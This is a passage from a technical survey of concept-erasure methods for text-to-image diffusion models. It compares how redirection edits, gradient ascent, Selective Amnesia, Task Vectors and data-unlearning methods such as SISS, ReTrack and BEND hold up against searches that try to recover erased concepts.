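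0.6 · (0, 1) + 0.8 · (a, b) = (0.6, 0.8)

which gives a = 0.75 and b = 0.25. The new matrix has rows (0, 0.75) and (1, 0.25).

The target's word now produces the substitute's old output, and the preserved word's output is unchanged. But the substitute was not on the list of words to preserve, and its output has moved from (0, 1) to (0.75, 0.25), which is closer in direction to the target's old output than to its own. A prompt for the substitute would now produce something rather like the concept the edit was meant to erase.

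Subtracting the old matrix from the new one shows why. For an input (x₁, x₂), the edit adds

(x₁ − 0.75 x₂) · (−1, 1)

to the output. So every word moves along the same line, which runs between the target and the substitute. The factor in front is 1 for the target, 0 for the preserved word and −0.75 for the substitute, which therefore moves backwards. A real UCE edit with one target has the same form: all unlisted words move in a single direction, by amounts that depend on how they line up with the target. Putting the substitute on the preservation list is a sensible precaution.

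The matrix W is also still invertible, so the layer can produce every output it could before, even though the word has a new meaning. For example, the input (−1/3, 4/3) gives (1, 0), the target's old output.

This also holds beyond two dimensions. In the closed-form solution, W is the old matrix multiplied by M, the product of two brackets that contain only text vectors. M is the same for every layer and for both keys and values, so a UCE edit is equivalent to leaving the network unchanged and multiplying each word's vector by M before cross-attention. Unless M is singular, the edited network can still produce everything the original could, given different input vectors, so redirecting a word does not necessarily remove the concept.

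However, the text encoder can produce only some of the possible vectors, so there may be no prompt that gives a vector like (−1/3, 4/3). The edit might therefore work against ordinary prompts but fail against someone who can feed in vectors directly.

### RECE: redirecting what the first edit missed

RECE, introduced by Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024) in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, looks for inputs that still lead to the target concept and redirects those too. It starts with a UCE edit that redirects "nudity" to the empty prompt. It then solves a second least-squares problem to find the text vector whose output from the edited matrices is closest to the original matrices' output for "nudity". Given this vector, the edited model generated nude images again. RECE redirects the vector with another UCE edit and repeats the process.

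Each step of RECE has a closed-form solution, so the whole procedure takes 3.4 seconds, compared with 1.2 seconds for UCE on the same hardware and about an hour for ESD. Both RECE and UCE change only 2.23% of the weights in the denoising network.

Redirecting the found vectors without precautions badly damaged pictures of unrelated things, so Gong and colleagues penalise the length of the vector during the search. They prove that redirecting a vector of length zero would change nothing, and reason that redirecting a short one should change little.

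In a five-round test of RECE on nudity, only the vectors found in the first three rounds still produced nude images. RECE stops after the third round because redirecting the later vectors would only harm ordinary pictures. On the I2P prompts, a detector counted 646 exposed body parts from the unedited model, 186 after UCE and 66 after RECE.

The fourth round found nothing, but this doesn't prove that the model had lost the concept, because the search looks only for one short vector that imitates one word. Another attack, which searches for typed prompts, still recovered nudity from the finished RECE model in 65% of cases, down from 80% for UCE.

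The search also depends on how the model represents the original word. In 60 images that Stable Diffusion generated for "nudity", the detector found 89 female body parts and one male. Gong and colleagues suspect that the vectors they derive are also biased toward female bodies. Over the I2P prompts, RECE reduced the female count from 204 to 8 and the male count from 56 to 10, so more male than female parts remained.

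The two-dimensional example suggests another difficulty, which is that a later edit can undo an earlier one. Suppose a second edit redirects (−1/3, 4/3) to (0, 1) and again preserves (0.6, 0.8). Only one matrix does both, and it maps the original target word (1, 0) to (0.75, 0.25). This undoes most of the first edit, because a matrix acting on two dimensions can satisfy only two such conditions exactly. RECE is much less constrained, since it works in 768 dimensions and uses a penalty that keeps each edit close to the last. But every vector added to the list further constrains a matrix that all the other words also use.

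### STEREO: search first, then erase once

*STEREO* (Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) keeps the repeated search but replaces the closed-form edits with fine-tuning. The first of its two stages alternates between training the model away from the concept, much as ESD does, and searching for a text vector that makes the retrained model draw the concept again. Each round adds the new vector to a list.

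This repeated training wears the model down, so Srivatsan and colleagues throw the resulting model away and keep only the list. The second stage goes back to the original weights and trains them once against everything on the list. With a₁ to a_K for the prompts found in the first stage, s for a substitute prompt and θ* for the original weights, the training target is roughly

ε_goal = ε_θ*(x_t, ∅) + [ε_θ*(x_t, s) − ε_θ*(x_t, ∅)] − (1/K) Σ_i [ε_θ*(x_t, a_i) − ε_θ*(x_t, ∅)]

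The full version also rescales part of each bracket. The first bracket steers towards the substitute, and the sum steers away from all the found prompts. The sum is averaged so that a long list doesn't overwhelm the substitute. Unusually, the substitute prompts contain the target's name. For parachutes, one is "parachute in the sky". Steering towards it and away from "parachute" should leave the sky.

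Srivatsan and colleagues compared several ways of using the list to erase nudity. The table gives the success rate of an attack that searches for a new text vector, and the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how much the statistics of generated pictures differ from those of real ones. Lower values are better for both.

| Training | Attack success | FID |
|---|---|---|
| None (Stable Diffusion 1.4) | 94.7% | 14.1 |
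| First stage only | 54.7% | 50.3 |
| List with ESD's objective | 35.8% | 38.1 |
| List with Concept Ablation's objective | 86.3% | 19.9 |
| Full STEREO | 4.2% | 15.1 |

The Concept Ablation row is the most relevant to redirection. The method sends every prompt on the list to a fixed substitute, and the attack still succeeds 86% of the time. Steering away from the prompts with ESD's objective resists the attack better but ruins the images. STEREO needs both terms to resist the attack and keep image quality high.

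The search contributes less than STEREO's design might suggest. When the second stage used no found prompts and steered away only from the word "nudity", the attack succeeded 46% of the time, compared with 86% for ordinary ESD. Adding one found prompt to the list lowered the rate to 8%, and using two lowered it to 4%.

### Closing routes or removing the concept

Repetition might still turn redirection into removal if only a few routes led to a concept. Nguyen, Tran and Pham (2025) present some evidence for this in *SuMa*. They learned many text vectors that produced the same concept and used Concept Ablation to erase one of them. The others, whose cosine similarity to the erased vector (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular) was at least 0.6, stopped working too. A new search on the edited model found another working vector, but its similarity to the old ones was only 0.3 to 0.4.

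Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a concept occupies a subspace (a set of directions) and that an edit has to cover all of it. They then trained STEREO's second stage on vectors from successive searches. After it erased two vectors, a new search recovered the concept 85.32% of the time, compared with 3.21% after it erased three. Recovery declined much more gradually in Srivatsan and colleagues' nudity test, so the number needed probably varies. But both results suggest that there can be few ways to recover a concept.

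Nguyen and colleagues write that erasing the vectors together "successfully eradicates the model knowledge of the concept". Their tests don't establish that, because they all search for text inputs that produce the concept. Such a search would also fail if the model could still draw the concept but no text input made it do so.

The small example reaches that condition if the edit preserves the substitute (0, 1) instead of (0.6, 0.8). The new matrix then has rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). Every output is now a multiple of (0, 1), so no input gives the target's old output (1, 0). The edit also changes the output of the word (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1.4), which differs from the substitute's output only in length. Adding the penalty with λ = 0.1 makes the matrix invertible again, but the input that gives (1, 0) is then (11, −10), about fifteen times as long as the original word. Repeated redirection can plausibly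 push a real model towards this state, where it is almost impossible to call up the concept with text.

Like ESD-x, UCE and RECE edit only cross-attention, so an empty prompt should still produce the concept about as often as before. Both methods therefore steer the model away from the concept rather than remove it, no matter how many times the edit is repeated.

STEREO is harder to classify. For nudity and objects, it trains the layers outside cross-attention, as ESD-u does, and it steers away from the concept as well as towards a substitute. Both choices could lower the unconditional likelihood of the concept, so STEREO's robustness may depend as much on which layers it trains and how as on the number of routes to the concept it closes. However, Lu and colleagues found that even STEREO can sometimes complete an image of the concept that the original model started.

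### Limiting how far a word moves

UCE tries to move the target's output all the way to the substitute's, however far away that is. Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues (2026), in *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure*, argue that such moves change the weights more than necessary and harm neighbouring concepts. They train the key and value matrices for 1,000 steps with two losses that switch off once the target has moved far enough. With sim for cosine similarity, these are

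push: max( sim(Wc, W_old c) − m, 0 )

pull: max( 0.4 − sim(Wc, W_old s) / sim(W_old c, W_old s), 0 )

The push loss is positive until the target's similarity to its old output has fallen to m, a threshold the user sets according to how strong the erasure should be. The pull loss becomes positive if the target keeps less than 40% of its original similarity to the substitute. The target's output can settle anywhere that both losses are zero.

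The pull loss uses a ratio because targets start at very different distances from their substitutes. For 50 celebrities, the initial similarity ranged from 0.13 to 0.88. Under the 40% rule, the similarity should fall to 0.35 for the closest pair and 0.05 for the most distant. A fixed threshold of 0.35 would instead move the most distant target closer to its substitute. In Chatthee and colleagues' experiments, the ratio balanced erasure and preservation better than a fixed threshold did.

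The method also has two retention terms. One keeps the substitute's output pointing in its old direction, which guards against the drift in the two-dimensional example. The other keeps the model's prediction for the empty prompt close to the original at the highest noise level. With these terms and the restriction to key and value matrices, the method is designed to steer away from the concept rather than remove it.

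The table shows Nguyen and colleagues' results for nudity. The last column gives the distance between the edited model's pictures and the original model's for ordinary captions, where lower means less damage. Their method, SuMa, redirects a whole subspace of vectors to a nearby one by editing only the key and value matrices. DUO, from 2024, trains the model to prefer pictures from which an editing program has removed the nudity.

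| Method | Search for a text vector succeeds | Search for a prompt succeeds | Change in ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 79% | 92% | 4.05 |
| SuMa | not reported | 83% | not reported |
| STEREO | 4% | 8% | 139.47 |
| DUO | 1% | 47% | 6.44 |
| Push–pull | 20% | 83% | 1.43 |

Push–pull anchoring changes ordinary pictures least and resists the vector search much better than UCE. Against the prompt search, it does no better than SuMa and only slightly better than UCE, so redirecting a word more carefully mainly reduces the damage to ordinary pictures. The methods that resist both searches are STEREO and, to a lesser extent, DUO, and their training covers more than the path by which text affects the picture. The comparison may be slightly unfair to SuMa, which Nguyen and colleagues designed for narrow concepts such as a single character.

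Chatthee and colleagues suggest adding STEREO's search stage to their method to make it more robust. They also tested their method on FLUX, a newer generator built on a transformer, with three concepts: Barack Obama, Van Gogh and Mickey Mouse. Classifiers recognised the target in 1% of the pictures after push–pull anchoring and in 33% after UCE, which failed to erase Mickey Mouse. The figure for ESD was 0%, but ESD changed the other pictures about six times as much as push–pull anchoring did.

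## Raising the diffusion loss on the target

Redirection can leave the target's pictures as likely as before. The most direct way to try to make them less likely is gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse. The network learned to draw dogs by lowering its diffusion loss on pictures of dogs, so raising that loss should undo the learning. Lu and colleagues class gradient ascent as destruction-based removal, along with Task Vectors, which reverses the learning in a single subtraction.

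### Gradient ascent

In a step of ascent, the program computes the diffusion loss on a noisy picture of the target, as in ordinary training. It then calculates the gradient, which is the direction of change in the weights that raises this loss fastest. Ordinary training moves the weights a little way against the gradient, while ascent moves them along it:

θ ← θ + r ∇_θ ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, c)‖²

Here r is the step size. The prompt c can be empty, in which case ascent acts directly on the unconditional prediction.

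A squared error cannot fall below zero, but it can rise without limit. For a model with a single weight θ and the loss (θ − θ*)², the gradient is 2(θ − θ*). With a step size of 0.01, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from θ* by 0.98, so the steps shrink and training settles. Each step of gradient ascent multiplies the distance by 1.02, so after 500 steps it is about 20,000 times what it was.

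Nothing in this process marks the point at which the model has forgotten enough. Suppose that the weight starts 0.001 from θ* and that the target disappears at a distance of 1. Ascent gets there after about 350 steps, but the distance doubles every 35 steps, so it is 2 at step 385 and 20 at step 500. With half the step size, 500 steps multiply the distance by only 145, and the target survives. The result therefore depends on the step size and on when someone stops the run. (Many optimisers rescale their steps, which slows the runaway but doesn't end it.)

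The objective also doesn't specify which way the prediction should move. Each noisy image has one best prediction, and moving away from it in any direction raises the loss. A well-trained network starts close to that prediction, so its small accidental errors largely determine which way ascent pushes it. The predicted noise then grows, and because the sampler subtracts that noise to estimate the clean picture, the estimate eventually stops resembling a picture.

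Alberti, Hasanaliyev and colleagues (2025), in *Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, measured this on a model that draws celebrity faces without a prompt. They ran 60 steps of ascent on each of six training photographs, in separate runs. To test whether the model could still reproduce a photograph, they added noise to it, let the model remove the noise, and scored how similar the result was to the original. The score fell from 0.87 to 0.02, but the FID rose from 30.3 to 334.3, so the model no longer drew acceptable faces of anyone. In a second experiment, with handwritten digits, 100 steps cut the Inception score, a measure of quality and variety whose minimum is 1, from 9.6 to 1.3.

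Language-model researchers had already described the same failure. Zhang, Lin and colleagues named it catastrophic collapse in *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024). A model trained by ascent to forget some text forgot it only briefly, then lost its other abilities and produced gibberish. They traced the collapse to the gradient, which stays roughly the same size however thoroughly the model has forgotten an example, so training keeps changing the model at a steady rate. *Stable Forgetting* (2025) later proved that the weights and gradients can grow without bound. Squared error is worse because its gradient grows with the error. To prevent the collapse, Zhang and colleagues used a loss with a lower bound, whose gradient on an example shrinks as the model forgets it. The Hellinger loss of Novello and colleagues has a similar property, and its gradients stayed much smaller than those of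 squared error throughout their redirection runs.

### Why a higher loss does not prove a lower likelihood

Even if someone stops ascent at a good moment, the rise in the loss does not prove that the target's pictures have become less likely. Heng and Soh (2023) make this argument in *Selective Amnesia*. The log-likelihood of a picture splits into two parts:

log p_θ(x₀) = B(θ) + G(θ)

B is a constant minus a weighted sum of the squared errors at all noise levels. G is the KL divergence between the distribution of noisy images made by adding noise to x₀ and the distribution of those the model's sampler would have passed through on the way to x₀. A KL divergence is never negative, so B is a lower bound on the log-likelihood.

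Ordinary training raises B, the lower bound on the log-likelihood. Gradient ascent lowers B, but the log-likelihood may not fall with it. Suppose an image has a log-likelihood of −100 and B is −105. If ascent takes B down to −200, we know only that the log-likelihood is now at least −200. It could be −190, or it could still be −100, with the gap G having grown from 5 to 100. The usual diffusion loss also leaves out the weights in the sum, which makes its connection to the log-likelihood slightly weaker still.

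Heng and Soh tried the naive approach on a variational autoencoder (VAE), an older kind of generator in which an encoder compresses pictures and a decoder draws them. They lowered the bound for the digit 0 and added retention terms for the other digits. The model kept drawing zeros and drew the other digits much worse.

A VAE may be especially prone to this because training can lower the bound by spoiling the encoder, which widens the gap between the bound and the likelihood, while barely changing the decoder that draws the zeros. A diffusion model has no such encoder to spoil, since a fixed formula adds the noise and the network that determines the bound also draws the pictures. In Alberti and colleagues' experiment with faces, ascent did lower the likelihood. The negative log-likelihood of the photographs, which they calculated exactly, rose from 1.26 to 6.84. So the lower-bound argument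 shows that ascent on a diffusion model isn't guaranteed to lower the likelihood, but it doesn't show that ascent usually fails to do so.

### Selective Amnesia

Heng and Soh's solution is to maximise something instead. They choose a surrogate distribution q, which is a set of pictures that the model should associate with the target's prompt, and train the model to make those pictures likely. Their method, Selective Amnesia, maximises

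E_q[log p_θ(x | c)] − λ Σ_i (F_i/2) (θ_i − θ_i*)² + E_r[log p_θ(x | c_r)]

In the first term, x is a surrogate picture and c is the target's prompt. The second term penalises changes to the weights. F_i, the Fisher information, measures how sensitive the model's bound is to weight i, so changes to the weights that matter most are penalised most. The third term trains the model on pictures that it generated for other prompts c_r before the edit. Both likelihoods now have to increase, so it is valid to replace them with their lower bounds.

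A theorem connects fitting the surrogate to forgetting the target. If the original model fits its training data perfectly, the average log-likelihood of the target's pictures, given the target's prompt, is no higher under θ^q, the weights that best fit the surrogate, than under the original weights. A corollary is that if θ^q fits the surrogate perfectly, this log-likelihood drops by the KL divergence from the target's distribution to q, so a surrogate farther from the target lowers it more.

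The theorem is less informative than it seems, because if the original model already fits the data perfectly, no other weights can give the target's pictures a higher average log-likelihood. The surrogate does add the corollary, which gives the point where training will end and how far the likelihood will have fallen. But the corollary covers only the first term, and the real training run balances that term against the other two.

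The surrogate turns the method into a redirect. The theorem shows a decrease only in the likelihood given the prompt c, which corresponds to P(S_C | c), and doesn't cover P(S_C). In Stable Diffusion, Heng and Soh replaced "Brad Pitt" with generated pictures of "a middle aged man", and in another run with clowns. The first term is then almost the same as the cruder variant of Concept Ablation, which trains on pictures of the substitute under the target's caption. For digits and small photographs, they used random pixels as the surrogate, which still only changes what one label produces.

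As with other redirects, the edit also affects other prompts because they share the same weights. After Heng and Soh erased Angelina Jolie, the model also drew the film character Maleficent differently, although the prompt didn't name the actor. To erase nudity, they trained only the layers outside cross-attention, as ESD-u does, and used "a person wearing clothes" as the surrogate. On 1,000 pictures from the prompt "a photo of a naked person", a detector's count of exposed body parts fell 80%, from 3,845 to 768. On the less explicit I2P prompts, it fell 64%, from 809 to 292, while ESD-u reduced it to 133.

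Selective Amnesia still generated people more reliably than ESD-x did. After the edit to erase Brad Pitt, 6% of its pictures had no detectable face, compared with 35% for ESD-x and 10% for the unedited model. But a celebrity detector's average confidence that a face was Pitt's was higher for Selective Amnesia (0.075) than for ESD-x (0.020), compared with 0.606 for the unedited model.

The retention terms are essential but take a lot of compute. In a test that erased aeroplanes from a model trained on small photographs, removing the third term raised the FID for the other classes from 9.1 to 126. Heng and Soh's celebrity edits took about 20 hours on four GPUs, though they estimate that six hours on two would be enough.

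Panda, M S and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning in Diffusion models under Data Constraints*, object to this and propose a method that needs only the pictures the model should forget. It returns to gradient ascent on the diffusion loss and adds a penalty on weight changes, scaled by how much each weight varies between trained versions of the model. They describe the ascent term as minimising the log-likelihood, but the lemma they derive it from gives a lower bound, so Heng and Soh's objection applies to it.

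### Task Vectors

In *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors*, Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2024) wanted an edit that doesn't depend on a prompt. They had searched for text vectors that made an ESD model draw Van Gogh's style, and found them at most levels of similarity to the words "Van Gogh". ESD had disabled only the vectors close to the name.

Their method begins by teaching the model more about the target. They collect 30 pictures of it, half from Stable Diffusion and half from Google Images, and fine-tune the denoising network on them for 1,000 steps with an empty caption. This is ordinary descent, and it produces new weights θ_ft. The difference θ_ft − θ is the task vector, an idea that Ilharco and colleagues had introduced for other kinds of model. Pham and colleagues discard the fine-tuned model and subtract a multiple of the difference from the original weights:

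θ_new = θ − α (θ_ft − θ)

If fine-tuning moved a weight from 0.50 to 0.52, for example, an edit with α = 2 sets it to 0.46. Because the captions are empty, fine-tuning raises the unconditional likelihood of the target, and moving the weights in the opposite direction should lower it. This edit matches the definition of removal more closely than any of the redirects.

Task Vectors is related to gradient ascent, since moving the weights against a direction that lowers the loss on the target should raise that loss, at least for small moves. But the method computes every gradient during descent, where training is stable, and reverses direction only once. The size of the change is proportional to α, so it can't compound as it does under ascent.

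The one-weight example shows how the two are related. Suppose that θ_f is the best weight for the target's pictures and θ* is the original weight. Ascent with a penalty, as in Panda and colleagues' method, maximises

a (θ − θ_f)² − b (θ − θ*)²

If b is larger than a, the maximum is at

θ = θ* − [a/(b − a)] (θ_f − θ*)

which is a task-vector edit with α = a/(b − a). When b is twice a, α is 1, and when b is only 10% larger than a, α is 10. When b is smaller than a, there is no maximum and the weight runs away. A penalty can therefore give ascent a place to stop, but that place is very sensitive to the strength of the penalty. Choosing the penalty and choosing α amount to the same decision. In a real network the curvature differs from one weight to another, and Task Vectors uses a single α for all of them.

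Pham and colleagues compared the two kinds of edit exhaustively on a small digit generator whose prompts are lists of eight numbers. They erased the digit 0 from one copy by redirecting its prompt to the other nine digits, and from another copy with a task vector. Both edits worked in the ordinary test. A classifier recognised a 0 in 1.4% of the redirected model's pictures and 0.4% of the task-vector model's, down from 98.2% before the edits, and the other digits were almost unharmed. Pham and colleagues then tried every prompt on grids with up to six values for each number, or about 1.7 million prompts on the largest grid. With five values per number, some prompts made the redirected model draw a 0 with very high probability. The task-vector model remained much less likely to draw one at every grid size.

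On Stable Diffusion, α becomes difficult to choose. A small α removes the target only when the prompt names it, and a large one damages unrelated concepts. Pham and colleagues choose α with a procedure called Diverse Inversion, which finds 100 text vectors that each make the original model draw the target. The vectors differ from one another and lie in five bands of similarity to the concept's name. After a trial edit, they generate a picture from each vector and from the name, and record the highest CLIP score between any picture and the name. They raise α until this maximum is low enough, 0.24 in one test. With fewer than five vectors, a small α met the threshold, but a new search for vectors on the edited model still recovered Van Gogh's style.

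The 100 vectors come from a search on the original model, while an attacker would search the edited one. Pham and colleagues rely on such vectors often working on both. They also found that leaving some blocks of the network unedited preserved unrelated concepts, though the best blocks to leave unedited varied by concept.

When the prompt was just the object's name, Task Vectors erased less completely than ESD. After Task Vectors, a classifier still recognised the erased object in 10.8% of pictures on average over ten objects, and in 26.1% for French horns, compared with an average of 0.2% for ESD. This would be expected if the edit makes pictures of the object rarer but leaves guidance working, since guidance can still steer towards a rare concept. However, attacks that search for text inputs recovered far less from Task Vectors and from plain ascent than from ESD, as a later section describes.

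### Holding ascent in check

Much of the recent work on controlling gradient ascent comes from data unlearning, which aims to remove the influence of particular training images rather than a concept. Data unlearning has a clear standard, which is a model trained from scratch without those images. A concept has no complete list of training images, but anyone who collects some images of it can apply the same losses.

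Alberti and colleagues start from an identity. Let there be n training pictures, of which k must go. Write L_all, L_del and L_keep for the average diffusion loss over all the pictures, the deleted ones and the remaining ones. Then

L_keep = [n/(n − k)] L_all − [k/(n − k)] L_del

Training on the remaining pictures is the same as descending on the loss for the full set while gently ascending on the loss for the deleted ones. With 30,000 faces and one to delete, the ascent term has a weight of 1/29,999. At that weight the ascent is safe, because the total is still an ordinary loss on the remaining pictures and cannot fall below zero. It is also very slow, and fine-tuning on the remaining faces for 60 steps left the similarity score unchanged at 0.87.

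To speed up forgetting, Alberti and colleagues multiply the ascent term by 1 + s. The total loss then has no lower bound near the deleted picture, where noisy versions of other pictures rarely fall and the ascent term outweighs the descent term. They therefore adjust s during training to keep the forgetting gradient about 10% as long as the retention gradient. Even if the two gradients point in opposite directions, the combined step keeps at least 90% of its movement towards lower retention loss, so a small enough step always improves the model on the remaining pictures. This rule keeps the forgetting term from dominating, but ascent still has no natural stopping point.

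SISS (Subtracted Importance Sampled Scores) is named for the way it saves computation. Computing the two terms separately would take two passes through the network, one for a noisy version of a kept picture and one for a noisy version of the deleted picture. SISS instead draws one noisy image from a mixture of the two distributions and uses it in both terms, weighting each term by how probable that image is as a noisy version of that term's picture. A parameter λ sets the proportions of the mixture. In theory every λ gives the same loss, but in practice λ = 0 behaved like fine-tuning on the remaining pictures, and λ = 1 behaved like plain ascent. Alberti and colleagues use λ = 0.5, which also keeps both weights at or below 2.

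The table gives their results for the celebrity faces. EraseDiff, an earlier method, trains the prediction for the deleted picture towards random noise while also training on the remaining pictures.

| Method | Similarity to the deleted face | Negative log-likelihood | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0.87 | 1.26 | 30.3 |
| Fine-tuning on remaining faces | 0.87 | 1.24 | 19.6 |
| Plain ascent | 0.02 | 6.84 | 334.3 |
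| EraseDiff | 0.19 | 4.45 | 117.8 |
| SISS, λ = 0.5 | 0.36 | 1.44 | 25.1 |
| Both terms, two passes | 0.32 | 1.59 | 20.1 |

EraseDiff has a fixed target, which gives its loss a lower bound, but it still degraded the images, so a lower bound alone is not enough. The last row shows that controlling the gradient matters more than importance sampling, which mainly halves the computation.

Alberti and colleagues' experiment with digits measures removal more directly, because the model takes no prompt and the fraction of pictures that show the target is P(S_C). They added one picture of a T-shirt to the training data, making up 1% of it, and the trained model generated the T-shirt 0.74% of the time. After 300 steps of SISS, the T-shirt didn't appear in any of 30,720 samples, and the Inception score fell from 9.6 to 9.2. The picture's negative log-likelihood was 8.09, compared with 6.17 for a model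 trained without it, so the edit made the T-shirt less likely than leaving it out of the training data would have.

The chance of generating a particular picture can also fall sharply while its likelihood barely changes. With λ = 0, the generation rate fell from 0.74% to 0.003%, while the negative log-likelihood rose only from 1.00 to 1.04.

Alberti and colleagues tested SISS on 45 prompts that made Stable Diffusion reproduce a training picture, and it stopped the copying for nearly 90% of them. They first had to alter the prompts by hand, because many produced only the memorised picture and so gave no examples of what to retain.

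### Redirecting pictures instead of prompts

Shi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ReTrack*, reject ascent altogether. They call the ascent terms in plain ascent and SISS biased, meaning that the weights that minimise the loss differ from those of a model trained only on the remaining pictures. Fine-tuning on the remaining pictures is unbiased, but it hardly ever trains on the noisy images around the deleted picture, where the model's behaviour needs to change.

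ReTrack keeps the unbiased target but trains on noisy versions of the deleted picture. The network learns to treat them as noisy versions of the remaining pictures, with each remaining picture weighted by how likely it is to have produced the noisy image. The best prediction for any noisy image is the same as in ordinary training on the remaining pictures, so the minimum doesn't change. The weights fall off very fast with distance, so ReTrack keeps only the few nearest neighbours of the deleted picture.

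This method also redirects, but it redirects noisy images regardless of the prompt. It can therefore lower the unconditional likelihood of the deleted picture, as removal requires, using a squared error that has a definite minimum.

*BEND* (Leghettas and Püschel, 2026) examined the target that ReTrack trains Stable Diffusion towards. The model's latents have 16,384 dimensions, and in so many dimensions the nearest remaining picture gets practically all the weight in the target. The effective number of remaining pictures contributing to the target was 1.00 over the lower 40% of noise levels and only 1.4 at the highest. The nearest picture tended to resemble the memorised one, scoring 0.36 on average on a similarity scale where 0.5 indicates significant copying, compared with 0.17 for the remaining pictures as a whole. It scored above 0.5 for 10 of the 48 memorised pictures, so for those ReTrack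 was training the model to produce a near-copy instead of a copy.

BEND redirects to the plain average of the remaining pictures for the same prompt. An average of many pictures is blurry, and squared error would teach the model to draw the blur, so Leghettas and Püschel also change the loss. They use the family of Bregman divergences, which have the form

D(a, b) = Φ(a) − Φ(b) − ⟨∇Φ(b), a − b⟩

for a strictly convex function Φ. Squared error is the case Φ(u) = ½‖u‖². Every loss in the family is smallest when the prediction equals the average of its targets, so the choice of Φ doesn't affect the minimum. It does affect which errors training corrects first, and an unlearning run stops long before it reaches the minimum.

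BEND's Φ splits the error into seven bands, from coarse shapes to fine detail, and gives each band its own weight. An eighth parameter shifts emphasis between low and high noise levels. If the coarse bands have the most weight, a sharp picture with the same layout as the blurry average has only a small weighted error. An automatic search chooses the eight values by doing a few dozen short unlearning runs and scoring the pictures from each on quality, fit to the prompt and similarity to the memorised picture.

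A single BEND model erased all 48 pictures at once, with an average similarity of 0.084 to the originals, compared with 0.094 to 0.120 for ReTrack's versions. The gap was larger on an automatic quality score, where BEND matched the unedited model at 0.81 and ReTrack scored 0.64 to 0.69. In exchange, BEND loses some of ReTrack's theoretical neatness. At low noise levels, the plain average differs from what a model trained on the remaining pictures would predict, so the minimum of its loss is biased under Shi and colleagues' standard.

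SISS may still have an advantage over ReTrack when deletions accumulate. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Sequential Reappearance in Diffusion Data-Point Unlearning*, deleted 300 celebrity faces from one model, one after another, then checked whether the earlier ones were still gone. Of the faces each method initially erased, 49.8% had come back with ReTrack and 7.9% with SISS. After only 50 deletions, the rates were about equal, at 2.2% and 2.0%. ReTrack deliberately makes small corrections, which later training may undo more easily, much as a redirected concept seems easier to recover when its substitute is close to it.

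Kim and colleagues found that a face was more likely to return if the model could still easily remove noise from some slightly altered version of it. They changed SISS so that each step finds the altered version with the lowest loss and raises the loss on that version instead of on the original photograph. This cut the share of faces that came back after 300 deletions to 3.1%, with an FID of 23.1, compared with 21.8 for ordinary SISS.

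## What distribution the edited model samples from

Alberti and colleagues could judge the deletion of their T-shirt picture by comparing the edited model with one trained on the same digits without the T-shirt. Someone who erases dogs from Stable Diffusion has no such model, and first has to decide what a perfectly edited model would generate. Researchers have proposed at least three answers.

### Three candidate ideals

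One ideal is the retrained model, which would result from deleting every dog picture from the training data and starting again from scratch.

Another is the cut-out distribution. It keeps the old model's distribution, sets the probability of every picture in S_C to zero and scales up the rest until the total is 1 again. Ahn, Yoon and Baik (2026), in *EGLOCE*, write it separately for each prompt:

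p_safe(x | c) ∝ p(x | c) · 1[x ∉ S_C]

The last factor is 1 for pictures without the concept and 0 for pictures with it, which is the ideal that destruction-based removal aims for. For the empty prompt, the change is tiny. If 5 pictures in 1,000 show dogs, each of the others becomes 0.5% more likely. For the prompt "a dog", the change is drastic. In the earlier example, dogs were 450 times as likely as wolves for that prompt, so if it produced only dogs and wolves, wolves would go from one picture in 451 to every picture.

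The last candidate, the substitute's distribution, applies only to prompts that name the target, and it amounts to a specification of guidance-based avoidance. *TRACE* (Carter, 2025) requires the edited model's pictures for such a prompt to be indistinguishable from those the original model draws when a neutral word replaces the target's name. All other prompts should give nearly the same pictures as before. These include the empty prompt, so the ideal model still draws five dogs in 1,000 pictures when given no text.

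Carter also proves that the specification holds if the target word and the neutral word have the same keys and values in every cross-attention layer. However, the edit meant to make them match moves both words, which the proof does not account for. In the two-dimensional example, with the target at (1, 0) and the neutral word at (0, 1), Carter's formula sends both to (0.5, 0.5), so it merges the words instead of redirecting the target to the neutral word.

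The retrained model would match the cut-out distribution if it reproduced the distribution of its training pictures exactly. Real models generalise, so a model trained without pictures of dogs might still produce something like a dog by combining features of wolves and foxes. Stable Diffusion 2.0, trained from scratch on filtered data, still produced about half as many exposed body parts as version 1.4 on the I2P prompts. The filter may have missed some pictures, or the model may have pieced bodies together from the remaining ones. Retraining also leaves the prompt "a dog" without a defined meaning, because no caption in the new data would contain it.

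### Why a list of pictures has an ideal and a concept does not

For a fixed list of pictures, the ideal is easy to write down. Let q be the distribution of all n training pictures and q_del that of the k pictures to delete. The distribution of the remaining pictures is

q_keep = [n/(n − k)] q − [k/(n − k)] q_del

This is the identity that Alberti and colleagues used for the diffusion loss, applied to densities. Two people with the same list get the same q_keep, and either can retrain on it to check an edit. The retrained models will differ slightly because training starts from random weights, but both approximate q_keep.

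A concept comes with no such list, partly because people can disagree about where it ends. If the concept is "dog", S_C may or may not include a bronze statue of a dog, a wolf-dog hybrid or a tiny spaniel in a crowd. Lu and colleagues ask whether erasing Van Gogh should also remove Edvard Munch, whose style is related, and whether erasing Munch should then affect Van Gogh. They conclude that it is often unclear what even an ideal algorithm should do. Conversely, Kim and colleagues point out that methods that define their target by its meaning cannot precisely remove one training picture while keeping related ones.

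Even once S_C is settled, the choice between the ideals depends on the purpose of the edit. A painter who objects to people typing the painter's name to make imitations may be content with the substitute's distribution. A developer worried about illegal images would want them to be improbable under every prompt, including the empty one.

### Redirection leaves two predictions that do not fit together

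Before any edit, the conditional and unconditional predictions describe one joint distribution of pictures and captions. The unconditional density is the average of the conditional ones over all captions:

p(x) = Σ_c p(c) p(x | c)

The derivation of guidance from Bayes' rule relies on this. Redirection changes one term on the right and leaves the left side alone.

Suppose that 5 of 1,000 training pictures show dogs and carry the caption "a dog", and that one shows a wolf and carries the caption "a wolf". A perfect redirection makes "a dog" produce the wolf. Averaging over the captions now gives six wolves and no dogs in 1,000 pictures, while the empty prompt still gives one wolf and five dogs. Bayes' rule then assigns the wolf picture the following probability of having the caption "a dog":

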